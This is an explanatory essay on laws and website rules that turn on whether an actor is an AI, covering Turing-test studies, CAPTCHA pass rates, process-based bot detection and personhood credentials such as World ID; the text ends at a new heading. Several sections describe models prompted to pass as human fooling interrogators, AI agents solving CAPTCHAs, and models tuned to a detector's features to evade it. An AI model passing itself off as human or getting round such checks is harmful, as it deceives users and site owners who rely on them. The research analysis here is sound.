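# Rules that depend on whether something is an AI, as AI systems become humanlike

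## Rules that depend on whether something is an AI, and why the line is blurring

Many laws, contracts and website policies apply to an actor only because it is an AI, or only because it is a human. These are *status rules*, which depend on what an actor is or what produced a piece of content. Most older laws are *functional rules*, which depend on conduct or its effect. The ban on fraud, for example, covers anyone who takes money by deception, and the victim has the same claim whether a person typed the lie or a program generated it. Functional rules are usually *substrate-neutral*, meaning they apply in the same way whether the actor is biological or a machine.

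Status rules take several forms. One is a disclosure duty, such as California's bot law, which since 2019 has forbidden using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to make a sale or sway a vote. Another is an access test, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of warped letters or street photographs that a website shows before it lets a visitor in. CAPTCHAs are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines, though software now often passes them. A personhood credential is digital proof that its holder is a real, distinct person, without revealing which one. A liability rule might make a company pay for any harm its AI causes, with no proof of fault, while a person who caused the same harm would pay only if they had been careless.

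Some status rules require a human, while others restrict machines. From 1 January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent, either within 15 minutes of asking or by appointment within one business day, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A company cannot meet this requirement with a chatbot, however good the chatbot is.

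The same worry can often lead to either type of rule. A forum with a spam problem can ban bots, or it can cap the number of posts per account per hour. Enforcing the cap only requires counting posts, but enforcing the ban requires someone to find out whether a bot runs each account, and how hard that is depends on who has to do it.

The *operator*, the person or company that runs an AI system and offers it to others, normally knows when an AI is acting, so a disclosure duty on operators does not normally require detection. If an operator lies, a regulator must prove it from server logs, invoices or staff testimony. The *counterparty* is whoever faces the actor, such as a website, a caller or a forum moderator, and can usually judge only by the actor's behaviour. A *certifier* is a third party that checks a person by means other than behaviour, such as an identity document or an eye scan,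 and then vouches for the result.

*Convergence*, the narrowing of observable differences between AI and human behaviour, hurts the counterparty most directly. An operator still knows that it runs a chatbot, even when the chatbot sounds human.

### What the law means by an AI system

Convergence also leaves the main legal definitions intact, because they never relied on AI behaving differently from people. *Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", such as forecasts, text, advice or decisions. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definition many governments have borrowed, uses nearly the same words in its 2023 version. The resemblance is deliberate, since *Recital 12* of the AI Act calls for close alignment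 with the work of international organisations.

Neither text refers to conversation, appearance or resemblance to a person. A model that learns to predict when a factory pump will fail clearly fits the definition, though nobody would mistake it for a person. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that ran on hand-written rules, probably falls outside the EU definition, even though people took it for human and some still do. The Commission's guidelines exclude classical heuristic systems, basic data processing and simple prediction tools, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems*.

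The boundaries of the definition are unclear. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) are not binding, warn against applying the definition mechanically, and leave the authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The legal scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley have warned that any legal definition of robots will cover the wrong things. This dispute is about which kinds of software count, and it would be just as unresolved if no chatbot had ever fooled anyone. The evidence that would settle it is in the code and on the servers, which the operator can inspect but the other party cannot.

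### How well people can tell

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants (*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, PNAS, May 2026). Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with a person and one with an AI system, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games with a median length of eight messages.

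The language models played under two sets of instructions. The short version told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and gave it some background on the game and recent news. The longer one added the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games that lasted fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which interrogators took for the human in 89 of 150 games, or 59%. That is only marginally above chance after statistical correction.

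A counterparty can use a *likelihood ratio* to judge how strongly a verdict of "human" indicates a real person. The ratio is how many times as often real people receive that verdict as machines do. At a ratio of 1, the verdict carries no information, and below 1, it is evidence of a machine. In the table, which uses Jones and Bergen's results, the ratio is the share of games in which interrogators chose the person divided by the share in which they chose the AI.

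| AI witness | Time limit | Chose the AI as human | Chose the person as human | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 5 min | 23% | 77% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 min | 36% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 5 min | 38% | 62% | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona | 5 min | 56% | 44% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 min | 59% | 41% | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 min | 73% | 27% | 0.4 |

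When GPT-4.5 had a persona, then, the witness judged human was more likely to be the machine. The persona rows matter most for enforcement, since an operator who wants to evade a rule can write such a prompt at no cost. The interrogators also knew that exactly one of the two witnesses was human and could compare them, whereas someone who receives a single message from a stranger has neither advantage.

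On Jones and Bergen's reading, the outcome of the test depends on how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person and how far it departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. The test does not measure intelligence, or at least not in the way Turing had in mind, since interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The experiment also did not recruit specialists, train the interrogators, or let a conversation run for hours. There is some room for skill, since the most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or tried standard tricks for derailing a chatbot, such as telling it to ignore its instructions. But few people did so, and neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted success.

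A newer model has since passed in a setting where its testers expected it to fail. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, a language with relatively little training data and a wide gap between its written and spoken forms. In 36 games, the judges made 17 correct final choices and 16 wrong ones, with three undecided. The sample is small, so judges may still be somewhat better than chance, and the model had the advantage of being told to match the length of the human's answer. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of humanity in 23 exchanges but were right in only two of them. Bergen had commented that earlier models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 worked it out well enough to pass, writing its own persona prompt from a short description of the experiment.

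Knowing someone may help people tell them from an AI imitation, though the evidence is thin. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system built to imitate one of the paper's authors from ten years of private messages. That author's friends and colleagues questioned it and picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend who was also impersonating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from chance.

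Voice lagged behind text, at least in 2025. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, played recorded conversations to 397 people, who judged nine speech-to-speech systems human between 7% and 31% of the time. The systems made sense, but their flat rhythm, misplaced stress and lack of hesitation or feeling gave them away. The judgements run only to September 2025 and cover systems such as GPT-4o that newer ones have replaced, so they give little assurance that someone answering a phone today could recognise an AI. Developers are also working directly on the remaining differences. For *HAL* (2026), a project to make models more humanlike, researchers had a language model judge 557 games from Jones and Bergen's released transcripts and explain its verdicts, then condensed the 2,735 reasons into 32 traits of human conversation. Developers can use a published list like this to remove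 the signs that give a model away.

### People who sound like machines

The listeners in Li and colleagues' experiment also made the opposite mistake, taking human speakers for machines in 13% of judgements on English recordings and 30% on Chinese ones. Wrongly classing a human as an AI is called a *false positive*. Convergence produces more false positives when people begin to talk like the software.

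There is decent evidence that people pick up chatbots' word choices, in small ways. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched unscripted podcasts for words that ChatGPT favours (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024). They used other words with a similar history to estimate how often speakers would have used each word anyway. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The same team then had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its variant 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

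Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a more modest shift in 22.1 million words of podcast talk. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after 2022 and six became less common, but only five of the increases were individually statistically significant. They do not settle on a cause. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, also found an imbalance in real ChatGPT transcripts in eight languages. Users echoed the chatbot's wording about as much as people echo one another, while the chatbot echoed its users at roughly twice their rate for small grammatical words and, in English, three times their rate for nouns. The transcripts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but if newer models behave similarly, most of the narrowing between human and chatbot language comes from the chatbot.

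The rise in the use of "delve" did not last, either. Yakura and colleagues report that its excess use peaked around mid-2024, at about the time OpenAI released a newer model for free and the public came to know the word as a mark of ChatGPT. Over the following months its use fell below the expected level, so a moderator who still treated it as a sign of AI would have been suspecting the wrong people.

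Some jobs made people sound mechanical well before AI systems became humanlike. Landymore, in *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, summarizes a June 2025 Bloomberg report on call-centre workers whose callers demand to speak to a human. Jessica Lindsey, who took calls for American Express, tried coughing and giggling to prove she was human, and callers shouted and hung up. A colleague estimated that someone asked him about once a week whether he was an AI, and one customer questioned him for 20 minutes. Their employer required them to follow a script, and monitoring software in such workplaces can flag a wrong word or even a wrong tone. Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI* quotes a passage of the report saying that callers have often just struggled through an automated menu when Lindsey begins reading the approved text. These are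 a few workers' accounts and don't show how often this happens. Still, it is hard to see how an honest caller could test whether someone is human when that person's job forbids departing from the script.

### When a person and an AI act together

So far each actor has been either a person or a machine, but a good deal of ordinary conduct is *mixed conduct*, produced by a human and an AI together. Suppose a landlady uses an AI assistant for her email. She sends its first draft to a tenant unchanged, rewrites half of the second, and lets the assistant send the third by itself while she sleeps. The tenant sees three messages from the same address in much the same voice. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine such an assistant replying just as its owner would, without recipients knowing that an AI wrote the reply.

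Writing that mixes human and AI work is already common. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 15 million biomedical abstracts, which implies that at least 13.5% of those published in 2024 were processed with a language model. That figure doesn't distinguish a corrected comma from a wholly generated text, but the extent of AI use affects the writing. In a randomized trial reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who relied heavily on AI clustered separately from human essays in content, while essays by people who only asked it for advice stayed closer to the human ones. The heavy users also felt that their essays were less in their own voice.

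In this case, the counterparty isn't the only one who may not know whether an AI wrote a message. The company that runs the landlady's assistant knows that it produced a draft, but may not know whether she changed it before sending it. A certifier can confirm that a real person holds the account without knowing who wrote the third email. Even with a record of every keystroke, applying a rule about messages "from an AI" would require someone to decide how much of the second email the landlady had to write for it to count as hers. A rule against misstating the terms of the deposit covers all three emails without that decision.

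## CAPTCHAs: tests that a machine is supposed to fail

A website owner usually has to judge visitors by what they do, and a CAPTCHA automates that judgement. The name is a loose acronym for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". A person asked the questions in Turing's version, but a program sets and marks a CAPTCHA, which makes it practical to test every visitor.

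A CAPTCHA is a classifier, a procedure that sorts cases into groups by something it can measure. It treats visitors who solve the puzzle as human and those who fail as machines. It is wrong when a person fails, which is a false positive, or when a machine passes. A harder puzzle usually stops more people and more machines, so it is an improvement only if it gives machines more trouble than it gives people.

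In 2003, Luis von Ahn and three other computer scientists set out the principle of building the test on a problem that AI cannot yet solve. Advances in machine reading and vision have therefore weakened one version after another. The first CAPTCHAs showed warped letters. Once software could read those, sites turned to grids of photographs in which the visitor had to pick out every bus or traffic light. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a later shift towards puzzles that involve reasoning, clicking and dragging, and towards checks on the visitor's behaviour. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021), a survey of the first twenty years, cites designs built on sliders, games and cursor movements.

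In 2018 Google released a version of its reCAPTCHA service with no puzzle and no box to tick, according to a timeline in course notes from Rutgers University. It scores each visitor's risk in the background, so the visitor may never learn that a test took place. Such scores can draw on how someone moves around a page and which browser and device they use. The site's owner chooses the score at which to block a visitor or ask for more proof.

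Many sites still used puzzles, but machines were getting better at solving them. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared people's results on the CAPTCHAs then in use with published results for bots, and found that the bots were more accurate and generally faster. Most of those bots were built for one kind of puzzle. According to the Rutgers University timeline, a team at ETH Zürich reached a 100% solve rate on reCAPTCHA in 2024, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a general-purpose product, passed Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" check in 2025.

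### What a pass tells a website

Benchmarks report how often people and machines pass, but a website owner needs to know how likely a visitor who has passed is to be human. The odds that such a visitor is human equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people who pass divided by the share of machines that pass.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Open CaptchaWorld*, collected 225 puzzles of 20 modern types and gave them to people and to AI agents working in a browser. People solved 93.3%, while the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40.0%. The likelihood ratio for a solved puzzle, comparing people with that agent, is about 2.3.

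Suppose 1,000 people and 1,000 machines each try one puzzle on a site and pass at those rates. The site admits 933 people and 400 machines, so a visitor who passes has a 70% chance of being human, up from 50% before the test. It turns away 67 people and 600 machines. Failing is more informative than passing here, since 90% of those who fail are machines.

The 70% figure depends on the mix of traffic as well as the puzzle. If nine in ten visitors are machines, a visitor who passes has only a 21% chance of being human, at the same pass rates. Retries also weaken the test. A site that allows three attempts will admit almost every person, but a machine that passes 40% of the time will get through in 78% of cases, if the attempts are independent. The ratio of human to machine pass rates then falls to about 1.3, and with evenly mixed traffic, a visitor who passes has a 56% chance of being human.

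If the machines improve until they also pass 93.3% of the time, the ratio becomes 1. The site then admits 933 people and 933 machines, the same mix it started with, and half of the visitors it turns away are people. The puzzle still blocks some machines, but only about as many as the site would block by turning away one visitor in fifteen at random.

Machines have also overtaken people on some puzzles. In *GestaltBench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a small prototype CAPTCHA in which the visitor sees nine images and must select every one that contains a given target. In four of the 16 puzzles, the images were animals reduced to patches of black and white. Seven people got these four puzzles completely right 57% of the time, while two Chinese models, GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.7-Plus, solved all four. The ratio of the human pass rate to either model's is therefore 0.57, and if equal numbers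 of humans and machines took the test, only 36% of those who passed would be human. Such a puzzle would be more useful to a site meant to admit only AI. A site meant for people can't fix the test by admitting the visitors who fail, because any machine can fail on purpose.

### Pass rates in 2026

The 40% score from 2025 is out of date. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,000 new puzzles, 200 for each of the same 20 types. In results from September 2026, two human annotators solved 94.1% of them, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 69.2%, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 55.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 49.4%. The likelihood ratio for solving a puzzle, comparing humans with the best of the three models, is now about 1.4. The puzzles and the software around the models differ from those of Luo and colleagues, so the rise from 40% to 69% doesn't only reflect better models.

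The results behind that average vary widely by puzzle. On a task that involves choosing small patches of a picture, people solved 73.5% and no model solved more than 12.5%. On a task that involves holding down a button for a set time, all three commercial models scored 100% and people scored 98%. On the most familiar format, a three-by-three grid of images, people solved 65.5% and GPT-5.4 solved 64.0%. Passing that grid is therefore almost no evidence that a visitor is human, and about a third of people's attempts fail.

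In June 2026 Song and colleagues reported an even higher score. They tested eight models on ten families of puzzle. On plain web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8%, GPT-5.4 70.0%, Grok 4 58.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 35.4%, MiniMax-M2.7 20.2%, GLM-5V 16.2% and Qwen-Max 9.4%. Four of the top five models read warped text perfectly, and Grok 4 scored 97.75%. Claude Opus 4.6's overall score fell to 79.2% when the page contained distracting or misleading material, and to 62.0% on harder versions of five of the families. The results tables include no human pass rates, so these scores can't be used to calculate a likelihood ratio, and the harder versions may well be harder for people too.

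The differences among the eight models may matter little to a website, because someone who wants to get past a CAPTCHA can pick the best model available or a specialised one. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on CAPTCHA puzzles, and its score rose from 11.4% to 71.7%, higher than all three commercial systems they tested. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), published in September, describes a screen-operating agent that solved 48.6% of 1,050 spatial-reasoning puzzles. The next best, Seed-2.0-Pro, solved 43.8%. The puzzles come from *Spatial CAPTCHA*, a design that relies on skills such as mental rotation and seeing a scene from another viewpoint, and that was proposed in response to the failure of older image tests.

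Low scores can also mislead, because they may reflect the software that controls the mouse more than the model. MirrorCAPTCHA, presented at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026, contains 1,000 puzzles of 18 types. Zhang and colleagues report that every agent using a common browser framework scored zero on six of the types. They attribute such failures to the framework, which cannot perform some fine-grained actions.

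The most encouraging recent result for CAPTCHAs comes from a November 2026 prototype by Pu and colleagues. It uses images whose parts make sense only when seen as a whole, such as a word formed by the objects in a street scene. Across all 16 puzzles, seven people answered completely correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for both GLM-5V-Turbo and Qwen3.7-Plus and 12.5% for GPT-5.5. On the hidden words, people scored 96% and all three models scored zero.

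| Test | Best general model | Machine passes | People pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a pass is human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2025, all types | OpenAI o3 | 40.0% | 93.3% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2026, all types | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% | 94.1% | 1.4 | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues, image grid only | GPT-5.4 | 64.0% | 65.5% | 1.0 | 51% |
| Pu and colleagues, November 2026, all puzzles | GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus | 25.0% | 66.1% | 2.6 | 73% |
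| Pu and colleagues, black-and-white animals only | GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus | 100% | 57.1% | 0.6 | 36% |

The last column assumes that half of the traffic is automated and that every machine uses the model named.

The zero on hidden words comes from only three models attempting four puzzles each, and 12 straight failures are compatible with a true pass rate of around 20%. The models had also never trained for this kind of puzzle, and training can matter a lot, as the jump from 11% to 72% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows. Pu and colleagues themselves want the design tested against attackers who adapt to it before anyone deploys it. However, newer models don't automatically do better. On Pu and colleagues' full benchmark of 2,813 such images, GPT-5.1 recognised 22% and the newer GPT-5.5 only 16%. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and we can't tell from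 these scores how those models would do.

### Judging how the visitor solves it

A person and a machine can reach the same answer in different ways, and a site could look for the difference. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (May 2026), Rmus, Hardy and colleagues tried this with 30 tasks that each took less than a minute. Most were standard psychology experiments, such as choosing repeatedly among four decks of cards that carry different risks, or judging whether a rotated shape matches another. The set also included CAPTCHAs. The team recruited 100 people online, kept 97 after technical problems, and collected 50 runs each from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

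For every task they recorded a score and a set of *process features*, which measure how the participant went about it. In the card task, for example, one feature is how often someone returns to a deck that has just paid out. On 13 of the 30 tasks, the agents' scores did not differ reliably from people's. The researchers trained one classifier on the scores and another on the process features, and measured each by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen human run as more human than a randomly chosen agent run. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the 13 matched tasks, the classifier trained on scores had an AUC of 0.55, and the one trained on process features had an AUC of 0.88. On the CAPTCHAs, too, people and agents were equally successful but clicked through the grid differently.

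A classifier with an AUC of 0.88 still makes many errors, and a site that wanted to inconvenience only a few real people would have to let many agents through. The agents also worked from still screenshots while separate software carried out their clicks. The classifier may have partly detected that setup, which a developer could change. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with a company called Proof of Human, so they have a stake in the method, though they also tried hard to break it.

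For that part of the study they used three of the tasks and a classifier trained to distinguish the 97 people from eight ordinary models. It classified GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as human in at most 20% of runs. Centaur, which other researchers had trained on 10.7 million decisions by people in psychology experiments, was classified as human in 44%. Rmus and colleagues then tuned five open models of different sizes in two ways. One method trained a model to imitate people's individual choices, and the other also trained it to match people on the features that the classifier measures. The table shows the average share of runs classified as human.

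| What the tuning aimed at | Judged on the targeted features | Judged on other features of the same task | Judged on a different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| People's choices and the detector's features | 66% | 39% | 20% |

These shares limit the likelihood ratio. Even if a detector recognised every real person, its ratio could be no higher than 1 divided by the share of machines it lets through. For models tuned to the detector's features, that limit is 1.5 on average, and for the largest model, which fooled the detector in 90.5% of runs, it is 1.1. That is worse than the ratio for the puzzles of 2025. On an unfamiliar task, the limit rises to 5.

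So process-based detection works as long as the people tuning the agent don't know what the detector measures. Rmus and colleagues suggest continually generating new tasks. This may work, but the site would have to produce them faster than people can tune agents to pass them, and the experiment does not measure how long a new task would keep working once thousands of visitors had seen it.

Song and colleagues found a similar gap with a simpler check. For eight of their ten puzzle families, they ran a version that accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4's from 65.8% to 26.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 71.3% to 45.0%. A rule this strict may also reject people who click untidily, but we can't tell how many without human results.

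Researchers who run psychology experiments online face the same problem as website owners, since an AI agent can sign up for a paid study and submit plausible data. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested four models on ten such experiments, ten times each, through an ordinary browser. Each session was scored on whether the agent finished, how accurate it was, and whether its data showed patterns that people reliably produce, such as remembering the first items of a list best. The agents failed to finish many sessions. In the sessions they finished, they reproduced some of the human patterns reliably and others not at all.

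This supports the main finding of Rmus and colleagues with a different method, because Fernandez and colleagues applied fixed statistical tests for effects already in the literature instead of training a classifier. It is weaker support for using such patterns to screen visitors to a website. Their experiments have 16 to 200 trials, while the tasks of Rmus and colleagues have at most ten. A site also has to judge each visitor individually, and a pattern that appears reliably in a group of people may be absent from one person's session. Fernandez and colleagues also cite early evidence that agents can copy finer details of human behaviour, including the spread of response times.

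Many of the claims about detection come from people who sell it. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of Google's reCAPTCHA v2 challenges and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, while GPT-5 did much worse because it kept running out of time. Roundtable sells bot detection, so it gains when customers stop trusting puzzles. Its figures for these 2025 models are similar to those of academic teams, which is a reason to believe them. A vendor's claim that its own replacement works deserves more suspicion, particularly if the vendor hasn't published what share of real people the replacement blocks.

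### What the tests cost people

At a pass rate of 93.3% for people, 67,000 of every million human visitors to a site would fail their first puzzle. About 340,000 would fail on the prototype by Pu and colleagues, which has the best likelihood ratio in the comparison above. Puzzles that are hard for machines are often hard for people too. All three models failed the part of that prototype that blends animals into landscapes, but people got it right only 32% of the time.

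Pass rates also leave out people who give up. In 2023, Searles and colleagues studied participants who started their task but did not complete it. On a real site, a person who sees the puzzle and leaves looks much like a bot stopped by it, so an owner who counts blocked visitors may record a lost customer as a success.

CAPTCHAs are harder for some people than for others. A visual puzzle shuts out people who cannot see it, and Pu and colleagues warn that their designs may disadvantage people with visual impairments or different linguistic backgrounds. The wider benchmark has 12 groups of tasks. One, which they did not use in the prototype, consists of the dotted plates that opticians use to test for colour blindness. Other tasks require people to recognise Chinese idioms. Pu and colleagues conclude that accessible alternatives are necessary. But if a site offers an audio version alongside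 a picture, a machine only has to pass whichever is easier for it.

Scoring behaviour in the background spares people the puzzle, but someone who navigates by keyboard, uses a screen reader or has a tremor will not move through a page like the typical visitor. Rmus and colleagues define "human-like" by their 97 participants, and they acknowledge that this is a small sample from a single online recruitment service. A site that used such a baseline could treat unusual people as machines, and those people would find it hard to object because they would have no failed puzzle to point to.

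Pu and colleagues note that response times and interaction logs can also compromise people's privacy if someone links them to an identity or reuses them for profiling. Process-based tests collect even more personal data. The 30 tasks include digit span, a memory test found in standard intelligence scales, and delay discounting, which measures how strongly someone prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. A website that screened visitors this way would collect rough psychological measurements of everyone who wanted to log in.

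### A CAPTCHA as a price on volume

A defender of CAPTCHAs can accept all of this and reply that they were always meant to make abuse more expensive as well as to tell people from machines. Spam and mass account creation are profitable only because each message or account costs almost nothing. A puzzle adds to that cost even when machines solve it as well as people do.

Suppose that each attempt costs a spammer one cent in computing and the model passes 40% of the time. The spammer needs 2.5 attempts per success on average, so each account costs 2.5 cents and 100,000 accounts cost $2,500. If the model improves and passes 80% of the time, the cost falls to 1.25 cents per account, or $1,250 in total. The likelihood ratio has then fallen almost to 1, but the test still deters anyone who expects to earn less than 1.25 cents per account. For an ordinary person, ten seconds spent on the test is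 worth between five and six cents at $20 an hour. That is more than the spammer pays per account, but an ordinary person opens only one.

Read this way, a CAPTCHA is a functional rule because it adds a cost to opening an account, and nobody has to find out what the visitor is. That cost can also support other functional rules. A forum's limit on posts per account achieves little if new accounts are free, but it works better if each one costs something.

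This reading also changes whether a CAPTCHA should stop an AI agent that acts for someone. Zhang and colleagues point out that a single failed CAPTCHA can stop an agent's whole task, which its user may be fully entitled to do. If the purpose of the puzzle is to keep machines out, the agent should fail, even when a person sent it to book one dentist's appointment. If the purpose is to limit volume by making each request take some work, an agent that solves the puzzle has done that work, and the owner has no further reason to turn it away.

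CAPTCHAs are vulnerable because solving them with AI keeps getting cheaper. In 2025 Luo and colleagues found that their most accurate agent was expensive to run and that the cheaper ones solved fewer puzzles, so an attacker had to choose between accuracy and cost. That December, *COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) warned that off-the-shelf models let an attacker automate CAPTCHA solving cheaply. An owner can respond with harder or more frequent puzzles, but these also take up more of people's time. At some point a small refundable deposit, or a charge that starts only after the hundredth request, deters automated use just as well and does less harm to people who struggle with puzzles.

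A price also doesn't help when a rule depends on counting people. If a website wants one vote per person in a poll, a price of 1.25 cents per vote lets a campaign buy 10,000 votes for $125, and a higher price mainly favours whoever has more money. The website's owner still needs to know that a different person is behind each account, and a puzzle can't establish that because the same human can solve many of them.

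## Personhood credentials: World ID and proof that a person stands behind an account

A website that needs to count people can leave the job to a certifier. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how a certifier could vouch for people without the website learning who they are or the certifier learning which websites they visit. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, and several universities and digital identity projects. Cryptographers first proposed anonymous credentials in the 1980s, and the newer part of the paper was its argument that AI had made them urgent.

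Unlike a CAPTCHA, which tests behaviour, a personhood credential relies on two things that, according to Adler and colleagues, AI cannot do. It can't pass as a person offline, for example by turning up at an office with a passport, and it can't forge advanced cryptography. The first limit holds however well a chatbot writes. The second assumes that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, are too hard to solve in practice. In 2024 nobody knew how to solve them efficiently, but anyone who found a way, with or without AI, could forge credentials that relied on those problems.

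The proposal requires each issuer to give a person at most one credential. It also requires that nobody can use the credential to link what a person does on different services, even if the services and the issuer pool their records. The issuer can be a government, a company or a charity, and one person can hold credentials from several issuers.

### Issuing, proving and counting

The process starts with enrolment, when the issuer has to establish that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. It can check an identity document, measure a physical feature such as a fingerprint, or rely on people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant. Vouching is a weak check on duplicates, because someone with two separate circles of friends might get two credentials.

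The applicant's phone then creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that the issuer adds to its list of valid credentials. Each applicant may have only one key on the list. An issuer that enrols people by passport can mark a passport number as used without recording which key belongs to its holder.

To use the credential on a website, the person has to show that they hold a private key matching some entry on the list. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets them show this without revealing anything else. If they revealed which entry was theirs, websites could compare records and link the person's visits. In a common illustration, someone who has found Wally in a *Where's Wally?* picture covers the page with a much larger sheet of cardboard and shows him through a small hole in it. The onlooker can see that they have found Wally, but not where he is on the page. In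 the digital version, the phone does a calculation with the private key and sends the result. The website can check the result against the whole list but can't work out which entry it came from, and someone without a valid key has no practical way to produce a result that passes.

The website has now verified that the visitor holds a credential, but it can't tell whether the same person visited an hour ago. So the phone also computes a *nullifier*, a number derived from the credential and the website's identity. A person's nullifier is always the same on one website and unrelated to their nullifiers on other websites, and the website can't work backwards from it to the credential. Digital cash systems use a similar method to stop people from spending a coin twice. A forum can store the nullifiers and allow one account for each, or three. If a banned user returns with a new email address and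 a different browser, their nullifier is still the same.

None of this mathematics ties the key to a particular person, so anyone who obtains a private key can produce a valid proof. For this reason, Adler and colleagues also want credentials to expire, or holders to prove periodically that they are the people who enrolled.

### World ID

World, formerly Worldcoin, was already running the largest scheme of this kind in 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it. Adler and colleagues disclose that connection, say they do not endorse World ID, and leave open whether it meets their two requirements.

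A person enrols by looking into an Orb, a device about the size of a football. The Orb photographs the irises, whose patterns differ from one person to the next, and has sensors meant to detect a fake eye. Software turns the image into an *iris code*, a numerical summary of the pattern, and compares it with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. If none is similar enough to have come from the same person, World issues the credential. When the person later uses it on a website, the site receives a zero-knowledge proof, not the iris code. World has also rewarded people who enrol with its own cryptocurrency.

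According to *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026), World encrypts these records so that it can't read them, and it keeps no central database of individuals. The uniqueness check still has to compare each new iris with earlier ones, so some record of every enrolled iris must remain. The privacy claim therefore depends on how well World protects that record. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) points out that a stolen iris pattern is a lasting problem because its owner can't change it. The paper also quotes World's white paper, in which the company expects that "determined actors" may fool or compromise an Orb.

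World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By April 2026 it had almost 18 million users in 160 countries, according to Value the Markets' *World ID Upgrade Strengthens Biometric Identity Verification for Consumers and AI Agents*, though "sign-ups" and "users" may not count the same thing. Eighteen million people is about 0.2% of the world's population. Also in April, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported that World had struggled to get everyday internet users to join. In October World released its identity app in more than 150 countries, but the "Proof of Human" credential still requires a visit to an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), so downloads will overstate how many people have the credential.

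A valid World ID is good evidence that a real person enrolled, but so few people have enrolled that you can infer almost nothing from the lack of one. If a website's visitors were a random sample of the world's population, admitting only World ID holders would turn away about 998 of every 1,000.

### Lending the credential to an agent

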